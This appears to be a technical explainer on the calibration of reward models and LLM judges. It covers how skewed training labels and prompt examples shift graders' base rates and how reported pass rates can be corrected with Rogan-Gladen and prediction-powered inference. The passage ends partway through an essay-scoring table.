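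Fang and colleagues also object that the standard loss treats all pairs alike, however large the difference in quality. Their loss subtracts a margin from the score gap, as Meta's did for Llama 2. In Lambert's example, a pair rated 5 and 2 gets a margin of 3. The margin pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart, but the gap then equals the log odds plus the margin. If people prefer the better answer 90% of the time and the margin is 3, the model learns a gap of 5.2, which the sigmoid converts to a probability above 99%. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits at larger scale.

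### Using one threshold for every prompt

Suppose a reward model gives correct answers 5 and incorrect ones 3 on one question, but 1 and −1 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 2 accepts every answer to the first question and rejects every answer to the second. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to Bradley-Terry models, arguing that relative scores make it hard to set an acceptance threshold people can trust. Networks may avoid such large offsets between questions because they tend to treat similar prompts similarly, but the loss doesn't correct the offsets that do appear.

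Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, makes the constant explicit. *RewardUQ* writes the implied reward as a multiple of log(policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the loss. A developer who scores answers by the log ratio alone therefore leaves out an unknown amount for each prompt.

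Even without these offsets, a single threshold would be wrong if base rates differ across prompts, because answers to different prompts could then have equally strong evidence in their favor but different chances of being good.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They evaluated the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers, to convert each set of four scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They then compared these probabilities with how often each answer was correct.

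Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small error can make a maths answer entirely wrong, so a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in maths.

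This experiment is a limited test because exactly one answer in four is correct, whereas a policy's four samples might all be wrong. The benchmark therefore fixes the base rate at 25%, and a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero. The formula in the appendix may also be a problem. It divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards, which is correct if "reward" means the positive strength, but a Bradley-Terry model outputs the logarithm of the strength. With raw scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives the top answer 50%, and adding 10 to every score reduces this to 28%. Exponentiating the scores first gives the correct figure, 71%, in both cases. If the researchers used raw scores, their results partly reflect the arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

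*RewardUQ* measured calibration on pairs, using reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, for example from how much several trained models disagree. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, ECE was below 0.1 for both model sizes. But the researchers had chosen training settings that kept ECE below 0.05 on validation data, so ordinary reward models may be less well calibrated. The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities further from it.

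Two other studies report good calibration after fitting the scale to human labels or benchmark data. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a slope and intercept on half of RM-Bench, tested on the other half, and describes its reward model as well calibrated there. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fitted a slope to the score gaps of eight LLM judges, and seven had an ECE between 0.027 and 0.058. It fitted the slope on comparisons where people had a clear preference, then applied it to all comparisons, including near-ties, which is a mild version of training on easy pairs. As a sensitivity check, the paper also counts ties as half a win, which includes the harder pairs in the fit.

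These results suggest that reward models can predict comparison outcomes fairly well on pairs like those used to fit the scale. They don't show that the scale remains accurate on a policy's own answers, or that a single score measures how likely an answer is to be good.

### Giving the scores an absolute meaning

The smallest change is to add a centring term to the ranking loss. *RewardUQ* penalises (r_chosen + r_rejected)², which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. This matters because the paper uses the spread between several models' scores to measure uncertainty. If two models agree about every pair but their scores differ by a constant 10 points, the standard deviation is about 7 points, none of which reflects uncertainty about the answers.

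Montgomery and colleagues penalise the average of r² instead. This also shrinks the gaps between scores, so a strong penalty would make the model underconfident. It has a less obvious effect too, because the penalty covers all the answers to a problem. For a fixed gap between correct and incorrect answers, it is smallest when the scores average zero. If the gap is 2 points, a model that can recognise how hard a problem is would learn these scores:

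| Share of answers that are correct | Score of a correct answer | Score of an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

A threshold of 0.5 would reject correct answers to the easy problem, even though answers to that problem are more likely to be correct. Centring the scores sets the zero point, but a score of zero then means that an answer is average for its problem, not that it is equally likely to be good or bad.

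Ordinal probabilistic rewards replace the single score with a distribution over ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the probabilities of those ratings. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. If one answer has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the other is equally likely to get a 6 or a 3, the first wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

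Training on pairs alone still only raises the winners' ratings and lowers the losers'. The researchers therefore added labels that tie bad answers to ratings 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9. They grouped the ratings into these three levels and measured ECE against verified labels on RewardBench. ECE was 26.7% for the untrained language model, 10.6% after training on pairs and 5.2% with the quality labels. The comparison didn't include a Bradley-Terry model. The labels improved accuracy on a benchmark of checkable tasks by 1.1 to 2.1 points, but reduced it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points across all four model sizes. The researchers attribute this drop to noise in the labels, which came mostly from AI annotation.

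The most direct approach is to train on single labels instead of pairs. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled right or wrong with the cross-entropy loss. Their outputs are probabilities, so they reflect the base rate of the training labels and need the usual correction when that base rate changes. Many of them predict correctness after every token, and the final score depends on how a developer combines these predictions. Lambert's options include the mean and the product, which are 0.99 and 0.37 if a model gives 0.99 at each of 100 tokens.

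Chatbot users often give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a policy directly on such labels. It makes desirable answers more likely than they were under a reference model and undesirable ones less likely, weighting desirable examples by λ_D and undesirable ones by λ_U. The recommended weights roughly cancel any imbalance in the data, or slightly favour desirable examples. With 1,000 desirable and 9,000 undesirable examples, λ_D would be about nine times λ_U.

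Class weights in a cross-entropy loss shift the log odds by a constant. These weights work differently because KTO's loss uses the sigmoid itself rather than its logarithm. If users like a certain kind of answer with probability p, and KTO's reference point stays fixed, training pushes that answer's implied reward up when λ_D·p is greater than λ_U·(1 − p), and down otherwise. With equal weights, the threshold is p = 50%. With λ_D nine times λ_U, it is 10%, which is the base rate in this example. If the policy then improves until users like half of its answers, but the developer keeps the old weights, training will still reinforce answers that only 11% of users like.

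## What base rates do graders inherit from their data and prompts?

A reward model trained on pairs can't learn a base rate, but most process reward models learn from steps labelled one at a time, so the mix of labels affects their scores. LLM judges have no training labels for the task, but their judgments still reflect an implicit base rate, which the examples in the prompt can change.

### Why most steps are right when most solutions are wrong

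Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The dataset contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to maths problems. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that 73.1% of PRM800K's steps are correct but only 14.2% of its solutions are.

A single wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. The annotators also stopped at the first incorrect step, so any later steps have no labels. Suppose 100 solutions have ten labelled steps each, and 14 of the solutions are correct. The correct solutions have 140 correct steps, and each of the 86 wrong ones has nine correct steps and one incorrect step, so 91% of the steps are correct. The real share is lower, mostly because annotators could also mark a step as neutral, for example if it was valid but unhelpful.

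The low share of correct solutions is partly deliberate. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best reward model at the time, because they expected to learn more from labelling these. They considered the resulting dataset too biased towards wrong answers to train a grader of whole solutions, so they trained that grader on 100 random samples per problem instead.

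The base rate of good steps depends on how the developer treats neutral ones. *Athena* (2025) counts 76% of PRM800K's steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. The odds that a step is good are therefore about 7 to 1 if neutral steps are treated as good and about 3 to 1 if they are treated as bad. *Athena* reports a similar skew in two other datasets, with 81% good steps in a set of 300,000 automatic labels and 79% in its own smaller set.

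### How often process reward models accept wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues report how five graders perform on PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled steps. One grader is GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, and the other four are process reward models.

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 0.26 |
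| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 0.41 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 0.26 |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute graders' tendency to accept incorrect steps partly to skewed training labels, because cross-entropy training passes the skew on to the grader. But a grader can accept many incorrect steps because it is lenient or because it can't tell them from correct ones. Qwen-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B have the same J, although one accepts nearly every correct step and the other accepts just over half.

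A rough calculation can separate leniency from discrimination. If a grader's scores for correct and incorrect steps follow two bell curves of equal width, Qwen-PRM-7B's acceptance rates imply that the curves' centres are 1.2 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80. Holding discrimination at that level, we can calculate how a perfectly calibrated grader would behave if it accepted every step with at least a 50% chance of being correct.

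| Grader with the same discrimination | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B, as measured | 95% | 69% |
| Calibrated to a base rate of 84% | 98% | 80% |
| Calibrated to a base rate of 50% | 72% | 28% |

The 84% is the share of correct steps in PRMBench itself. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.1 wrong steps out of 13.4. When five steps in six are correct, weak evidence of an error isn't enough to bring the probability that a step is correct below 50%, so a calibrated grader with this discrimination would accept even more of the benchmark's incorrect steps than Qwen-PRM-7B does.

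So a high base rate can explain why the grader accepts 69% of incorrect steps instead of 28%. Weak discrimination explains why a grader strict enough to accept only 28% of incorrect steps would also reject 28% of correct ones. If the curves were twice as far apart, a grader calibrated to 84% would accept 32% of incorrect steps and still accept 97% of correct ones. By the same calculation, GPT-4o discriminates about as well as Qwen-PRM-7B but is stricter.

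Retraining on balanced labels made one grader only slightly stricter, although a large change would be expected if skewed labels were the main cause of its leniency. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-PRM-7B on matched pairs of correct and incorrect steps, still using the usual loss for single labels, and its acceptance of incorrect steps fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. Perhaps the fine-tuning was too light to remove the old base rate, or perhaps skewed labels were not the main cause. Training on the same data with a pairwise loss reduced the figure to 61.8%. PRISM, the paper's full method, combines pairwise training with harder negative examples and reduced it to 47.1%, but acceptance of correct steps also fell, to 87.3%. By the bell-curve calculation, most of PRISM's effect comes from greater strictness, although the paper's comparison across thresholds also shows a better trade-off between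 accepting correct steps and rejecting incorrect ones.

Wrong training labels are another possible cause. Developers often label a step automatically by checking whether solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this method overestimates some steps, because a model can make a mistake and later correct it. A grader trained on such labels learns to accept some mistakes, and changing the base rate won't fix this error.

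The benchmark's definition of an error also matters. Song and colleagues used GPT-4o to add several kinds of flaw to correct solutions, including redundant steps and circular reasoning. These two kinds make up more than a quarter of the steps labeled incorrect, although Song and colleagues say redundant steps don't affect correctness. Qwen-PRM-7B scores much worse on these two kinds than on errors of fact or logic.

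Rebalancing also does little to help a grader choose between solutions. *Athena* repeated the training solutions that contained errors, then used the trained grader to pick the best of eight answers to visual maths problems. Accuracy was 74.8% without repetition, 75.2% with two or five copies and 74.9% with ten. This fits the clinical evidence that rebalancing rarely improves discrimination.

A wrong base rate for steps can, in principle, change the ranking of whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Suppose one solution has two steps with probabilities of 70% each, and another has ten steps with probabilities of 93% each. The products are 0.490 and 0.484, so the short solution ranks higher. If skewed training triples the odds of every step, the products become 0.77 and 0.78, and the long solution ranks higher.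 Tripling the odds adds the same constant to every step's logit, which preserves the ranking of single steps but not necessarily of products.

### The implicit prior of a prompted judge

A prompted judge's implicit prior is the base rate that its behavior implies. People measure it as the judge's average verdict, because a calibrated judge's average probability equals the true share of good answers. If a judge accepts 70% of the answers in a set where 47% are good, its implicit prior is 70%.

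The name "implicit prior" is slightly misleading, because the number depends on the answers as well as the judge. For example, the judge from the first section has an average verdict of 60% when half the answers are good and 36% when a tenth are. An implicit prior therefore describes a judge with a particular prompt and set of answers. Some methods use the implicit prior to correct scores without labels.

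The prompt can influence a judge's base rate by changing its output probabilities. Many judges answer "Yes" or "No", and the verdict is whichever word has the higher logit. Anything in the prompt that raises the logit of "Yes" for every answer has the same effect as a higher base rate. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-3 favours the most common label among the examples in its prompt.

### Changing the examples in a judge's prompt

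Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether this also happens to judges. One model answered questions about videos from two benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. The researchers used the same 200 answers per benchmark throughout and changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt, so that one, two or three of them had the verdict "Yes". Two people also graded every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements.

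| Examples with a "Yes" verdict | NExT-QA: accepted (human consensus 56.5%) | False accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted (human consensus 63.5%) | False accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 50%, first set | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 50%, second set | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 75% | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

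With 25% or 50% "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human consensus. With 75% "Yes" examples, it was 29.5 points above the consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. The judge accepted more good answers and more bad ones. On the bell-curve calculation, its ability to tell them apart with the 75% set was within the range of the other three sets on both benchmarks, so the examples seem to have made the judge more lenient without changing that ability.

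The match at 25% and 50% was close because the judge's false accepts and false rejects happened to cancel. On NExT-QA with the second balanced set, the judge accepted 68% of good answers and 38% of bad ones. If only 10% of the answers had been good, a judge with those rates would have accepted 41% of all answers.

The experiment tested each skewed mix with only one set of examples, which it used for both benchmarks. The 75% set also had a different mix of question types from the others. Ahmad and colleagues argue that question type matters too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. They also cite a test with one example instead of four, in which "Yes" examples led to acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher on average than "No" examples. But each average covers only two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the "Yes" examples led to a slightly lower rate than one of the "No" examples.

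It is also unclear why examples that are 75% "Yes" raise the judge's acceptance rate but examples that are 25% "Yes" don't lower it. If the judge treated the examples as evidence about the base rate, the two shifts should be about the same size. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so mostly negative examples only cancel that lean. However, with balanced examples, its acceptance rate was below the human consensus in three cases out of four. The researchers could have tested their explanation with the logits of "Yes" and "No", but they did not record them.

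### How lenient are judges?

Judges can also be lenient without skewed examples. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 incorrect student programs. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of these models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would still be right about 91% of the time, because so little of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

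*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and desktop computers. The agents often failed, succeeding in 47% of the website attempts and 22% of the desktop attempts. The judges saw screenshots and the agent's actions, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with those of checking programs.

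| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% | 22% |

On the desktop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of successes and 37% of failures, so it accepted about half of all attempts when only 22% had succeeded. A high base rate could justify such leniency on PRMBench, but not here. The study's models are now more than a year old, and the stronger ones generally accepted fewer failures, so current models may be less lenient.

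On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 64% of failures when it could answer only "success" or "failure", but 53% when it could also answer "partial success", which the researchers counted as a failure. The rate also depended on the agent being judged. The same judge accepted 53% of failures by an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 37% of those by a weaker agent built on GPT-4o, probably because the stronger agent's failures were more convincing. The judge's error rates therefore don't stay fixed when the policy changes.

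### Did recalibration help?

Andrade and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to the judge's stated confidence, using 605 labelled attempts from the web tasks, but the share of failures that the judge caught rose only from 37% to 40%. The judge had given 74% of the attempts a confidence of at least 0.9. Platt scaling maps identical scores to the same new value, so it can't separate the successes from the failures among them.

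Platt scaling with a new threshold worked better on a finer score, the share of "success" verdicts when the judge assessed each attempt eight times. The judge then caught 68% of failures, up from 41% with a single verdict, but its acceptance of successes fell from 92% to 77%, so it mainly became less lenient. It worked better to have the judge describe how such a task is normally done before it saw the attempt. In the main test on web tasks, this raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 71%, while acceptance of successes fell only from 90% to 84%.

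Jain and colleagues instead corrected the estimated share of valid feedback from each model, without changing individual verdicts. They fitted every judge's true and false positive rates together with every model's share of valid feedback. With human labels for five models, the largest error on the remaining model averaged 1.2 percentage points. With no human labels, it was 15.8 points. Acceptance rates alone don't determine the share of valid feedback. A judge that accepts 94% of feedback could be perfect, with 94% of the feedback valid, or it could accept 98% of valid feedback and 78% of invalid feedback, with only 80% valid.

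A simpler method was to reject any item that at least four of the 14 judges rejected. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but it still caught only 31% of invalid feedback. Choosing the number four also required human labels.

### Feedback from users

Users rate only a small share of the answers they see, and that share is rarely representative. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, but only 1% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up while 5% of dissatisfied ones give a thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer gets 80 positive ratings and 100 negative ones, so the base rate of good answers in the data is 44%. If users who rate are otherwise typical, this is pure label shift, and the developer can correct it by multiplying the grader's odds that each answer is good by five.

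Many developers also use implicit feedback, such as whether a user copied an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that such data contains no definite negatives, because a satisfied user may read an answer and leave without copying it. People also often copy useful factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it.

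Suppose 80% of both factual and conversational answers are good, and users copy half of the good factual answers but only 5% of the good conversational ones. A grader that treats every uncopied answer as bad would learn base rates of 40% for factual answers and 4% for conversational ones, so no single constant can correct both.

Wang and colleagues assume that users who copy an answer always approve of it, while an uncopied answer may be good or bad. They train one model to estimate whether the user liked an answer and another to estimate whether the user was inclined to react. They combine the two estimates to calculate the probability that each uncopied answer was good, and use that probability as the answer's training label.

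Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training loss if those probabilities are correct, but copying data alone can't guarantee that they are. If users copy 10% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 20% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like 50% and copy a fifth. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so the result depends on the models' other assumptions. The assumption that users copy only answers they like can also fail, for example if a user copies a faulty answer to complain about it. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as a problem for future work.

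They tested the method on three datasets with known labels by simulating which good answers users would react to. When uncopied answers were treated as bad, the grader explained 55% of the variation in true preferences on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The method raised that share to 79%. It also raised the share from 15% to 52% on UltraFeedback and from 12% to 31% on HelpSteer, two datasets about answer quality. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted. However, the simulated users follow the rule that a copy means approval, so these tests can't measure how often real users break it.

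## How far off are the pass rates that a grader reports?

The pass rate that a grader reports is its average verdict. It equals the share of good answers only if the grader makes no errors or its two kinds of error happen to cancel. If π is the true share of good answers, the expected pass rate is:

reported rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) = FPR + J × π

The reported pass rate rises linearly with the share of good answers, from the false positive rate when none are good to the true positive rate when all are. A grader that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones will report a pass rate between 30% and 90%, however many answers are good.

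| True pass rate | Expected reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | +26 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 points |

False passes and false failures cancel when the true pass rate π equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 75% here. The reported rate is too high when π is below that point and too low when π is above it.

The error can be much larger with a weak judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models judge other models' reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On law questions, Gemma 3 12B was right 33% of the time, but Mistral Large passed 72% of its answers. The 95% confidence interval, 69% to 75%, missed the true rate because it accounted only for sampling error. Testing more answers would have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Landesberg and Narayan (2025),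 in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that ordinary 95% intervals on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

Differences between models' pass rates shrink to J times their true size, but the sampling noise hardly shrinks. With a J of 0.6, true pass rates of 60% and 70% are reported as 66% and 72%. The developer then needs about 2.6 times as many answers to detect the difference as with a perfect grader.

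### Solving for the true pass rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

π = (reported rate − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. A reported pass rate of 36% gives a corrected rate of (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 10%. When sampling noise pushes the result below 0 or above 1, Lee and colleagues truncate it to 0 or 1.

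The developer has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. With n test answers, m₁ labelled good answers and m₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

where p is the reported rate. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval from this formula, after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count so that it works for small samples. In their simulations the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

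Suppose the developer tests 1,000 answers, 36% pass, and people have labelled 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. Without the small-sample adjustment, the estimate is 10% plus or minus 14 points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because most of the test answers are bad. The developer would therefore do better to label more bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing:

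m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

With 200 labels, this means about 151 bad answers and 49 good ones, which narrows the margin to 12 points. The rule assumes that the grader's error rates are small, and for this grader it assigns too few labels to bad answers. The best split is about 186 bad answers and 14 good ones, with a margin of 11 points. Labelling 200 test answers at random would do almost as well, since about 180 of them would be bad.

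But if people label 200 random test answers, the developer could ignore the grader and report the share that people passed, which is 10% plus or minus only 4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels, assuming an unlimited supply of test answers. If the judge's two error rates are equal, J must be above 0.71, and even then the judge helps only at middling base rates. A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers helps when the base rate is between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark with human preferences.

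The correction doesn't always improve rankings either. Correcting every model's pass rate with the same two error rates can't change their order. The order can change only if each model gets its own error-rate estimates, which add noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using 100 random splits of the data. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the corrected ranking matched the human one in 37 splits and the raw ranking in none. With GPT-4.1, the corrected ranking matched in only 46 splits and the raw one in 86, because the researchers estimated the error rates from 10% of the labels. When they used 40%, the corrected ranking matched in 75 splits and the raw one in 61.

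### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's error rates. People label a random sample of the test answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the reported pass rate. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the test set − judge's rate on the sample)

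Suppose people grade a sample of 200 answers from the test set and pass 24 (12%). The judge passes 76 of the same 200 (38%), including 22 of the 24 that people passed. It passes only 36% of the whole test set, so the sample seems slightly better than the test set. The methods differ in how much they adjust for this.

| Method | λ | Estimate | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 12.0% | ±4.2 points |
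| PPI++ | 0.27 | 11.5% | ±3.9 points |
| PPI | 1 | 10.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1/J = 1.64 | 8.7% | ±10.3 points |

The margins assume a very large test set, a true pass rate of 10% and a judge with our usual rates of 90% and 30%. Fiedler proves the equivalence in the last row, where PPI++ with λ = 1/J becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. PPI++ normally chooses λ to minimise the variance, so it gives a poor judge little weight and relies mostly on the human labels.

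How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If the test set is large, PPI++ makes each human label worth about 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests from simulations that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts:

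ρ² = J² × π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

For our judge, ρ² is 0.38 at a base rate of 50%, so 200 labels combined with the judge's grades give as precise an estimate as 320 labels alone. At a base rate of 10%, ρ² is 0.14, and the same 200 labels are equivalent to only 233. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so the change in base rate alone moves it from nearly worthwhile to not worth using.

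### When the labelled answers have a different base rate

PPI needs labels for a random sample of the answers under test. Developers often have other labels instead, such as those for an older model's answers or for a set they balanced to study the judge's mistakes. For example, half of the labelled answers might be good when only 10% of the test answers are.

| Method | What must be the same in both sets | Estimate (truth: 10%) |
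|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | The base rate | 50% |
| PPI++ | The chance that an accepted or a rejected answer is good | 35% |
| PPI | The average gap between verdict and truth | 26% |
| Rogan-Gladen | The true and false positive rates | 10% |

PPI++ fails here because it relies on precision, which is 75% in the labelled set but 25% in the test set. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that varied the labelled set's base rate, where only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased.

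Landesberg and Narayan tested this on real data, although they generally recommend a different method, continuous calibration. They fit a rising curve that converts the judge's numerical score into an expected human label, then average the converted scores over the test set. This method uses more information than a pass/fail verdict provides, but the curve depends on the labelled set's base rate.

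One study used 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Answer A won about 51% of the test pairs, and the researchers varied its share of wins in the calibration set. When that share was 30%, continuous calibration underestimated A's win rate on the test pairs by 14 points, and when it was 70%, the method overestimated the rate by 14 points. In both cases, the error was about 70% of the gap between A's win rates in the calibration and test sets. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed below 0.7 points.

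When the base rates matched, however, continuous calibration had a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. Judging by these figures, the bias of continuous calibration outweighs its greater precision once the two base rates differ by more than about four or five points.

In another comparison in the same paper, where J averaged 0.41, the margin of error was 1.5 points for continuous calibration and 13.6 for Rogan-Gladen. The variance formulas predict a ratio of two or three between these margins rather than nine, so the matched result above is probably a better guide.

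The robust method becomes much less precise as J falls. On Fiedler's legal questions, J was about 0.18 for the answers used to estimate the error rates, so an error of one point in the reported rate became more than five points in the estimate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate for Gemma 3 was 35%, close to the true 33%, but its interval ran from 0% to 65%. PPI++ gave 37%, with an interval from 29% to 45%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can also be badly wrong if the error rates differ between models. On biology questions, it placed Gemma 3 behind another model by 33 points, when Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 5.

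*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for when labels are scarce. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the labelled data makes plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces variance, and it lowered the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods. The formula assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers have the same failure rate, so it doesn't correct for a difference between the two.

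### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues use an example to argue for balanced accuracy, the rescaled form of J. Two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 answers, 8.3% of which violate the policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable answers cleared | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

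Accuracy and F1 favour judge B, but judge A preserves 61% of a true difference between models and judge B only 49%.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked models best in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, they drew each judge's true and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1. Half of the simulated judges were therefore worse than guessing, which is unlike the choice most developers face.

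Balanced accuracy also ignores sampling noise. Judge B raises fewer false alarms, so its reported rates vary less from sample to sample. If two models have true violation rates of 5% and 10%, each judge needs about 1,260 answers from each model before the expected difference reaches 1.96 standard errors. Judge A is clearly better when violations are common, and judge B is slightly better when they are very rare. The correlation ρ accounts for both signal and noise when it is calculated at the base rate where the developer will use the judge.

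Collot and colleagues acknowledge three limits of balanced accuracy. It does not show which kind of error a judge makes, which matters to a safety team that wants to catch nearly every violation. It assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, which is false if the judge favours its own answers. With more than two categories, it weights a rare category as much as a common one, so a few noisy labels in the rare category can change the result.

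A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce misleading comparisons. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no true difference and ran standard significance tests on the raw judge scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error can agree closely with people and still have a small, consistent bias towards one side.

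### Grades on a scale of several points

With more than two grades, a confusion matrix M replaces the two error rates. Each column shows how the judge scores answers that deserve a particular grade. The expected distribution of the judge's scores is M times the true distribution, so the developer can estimate the true distribution by multiplying the reported distribution by the inverse of M.

Essay scoring shows why this matters. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compares a language model's scores with human scores for 500 essays, about 100 at each grade from 0 to 4. These are the results for a prompt without examples:

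| Human score | Model gave 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 57 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
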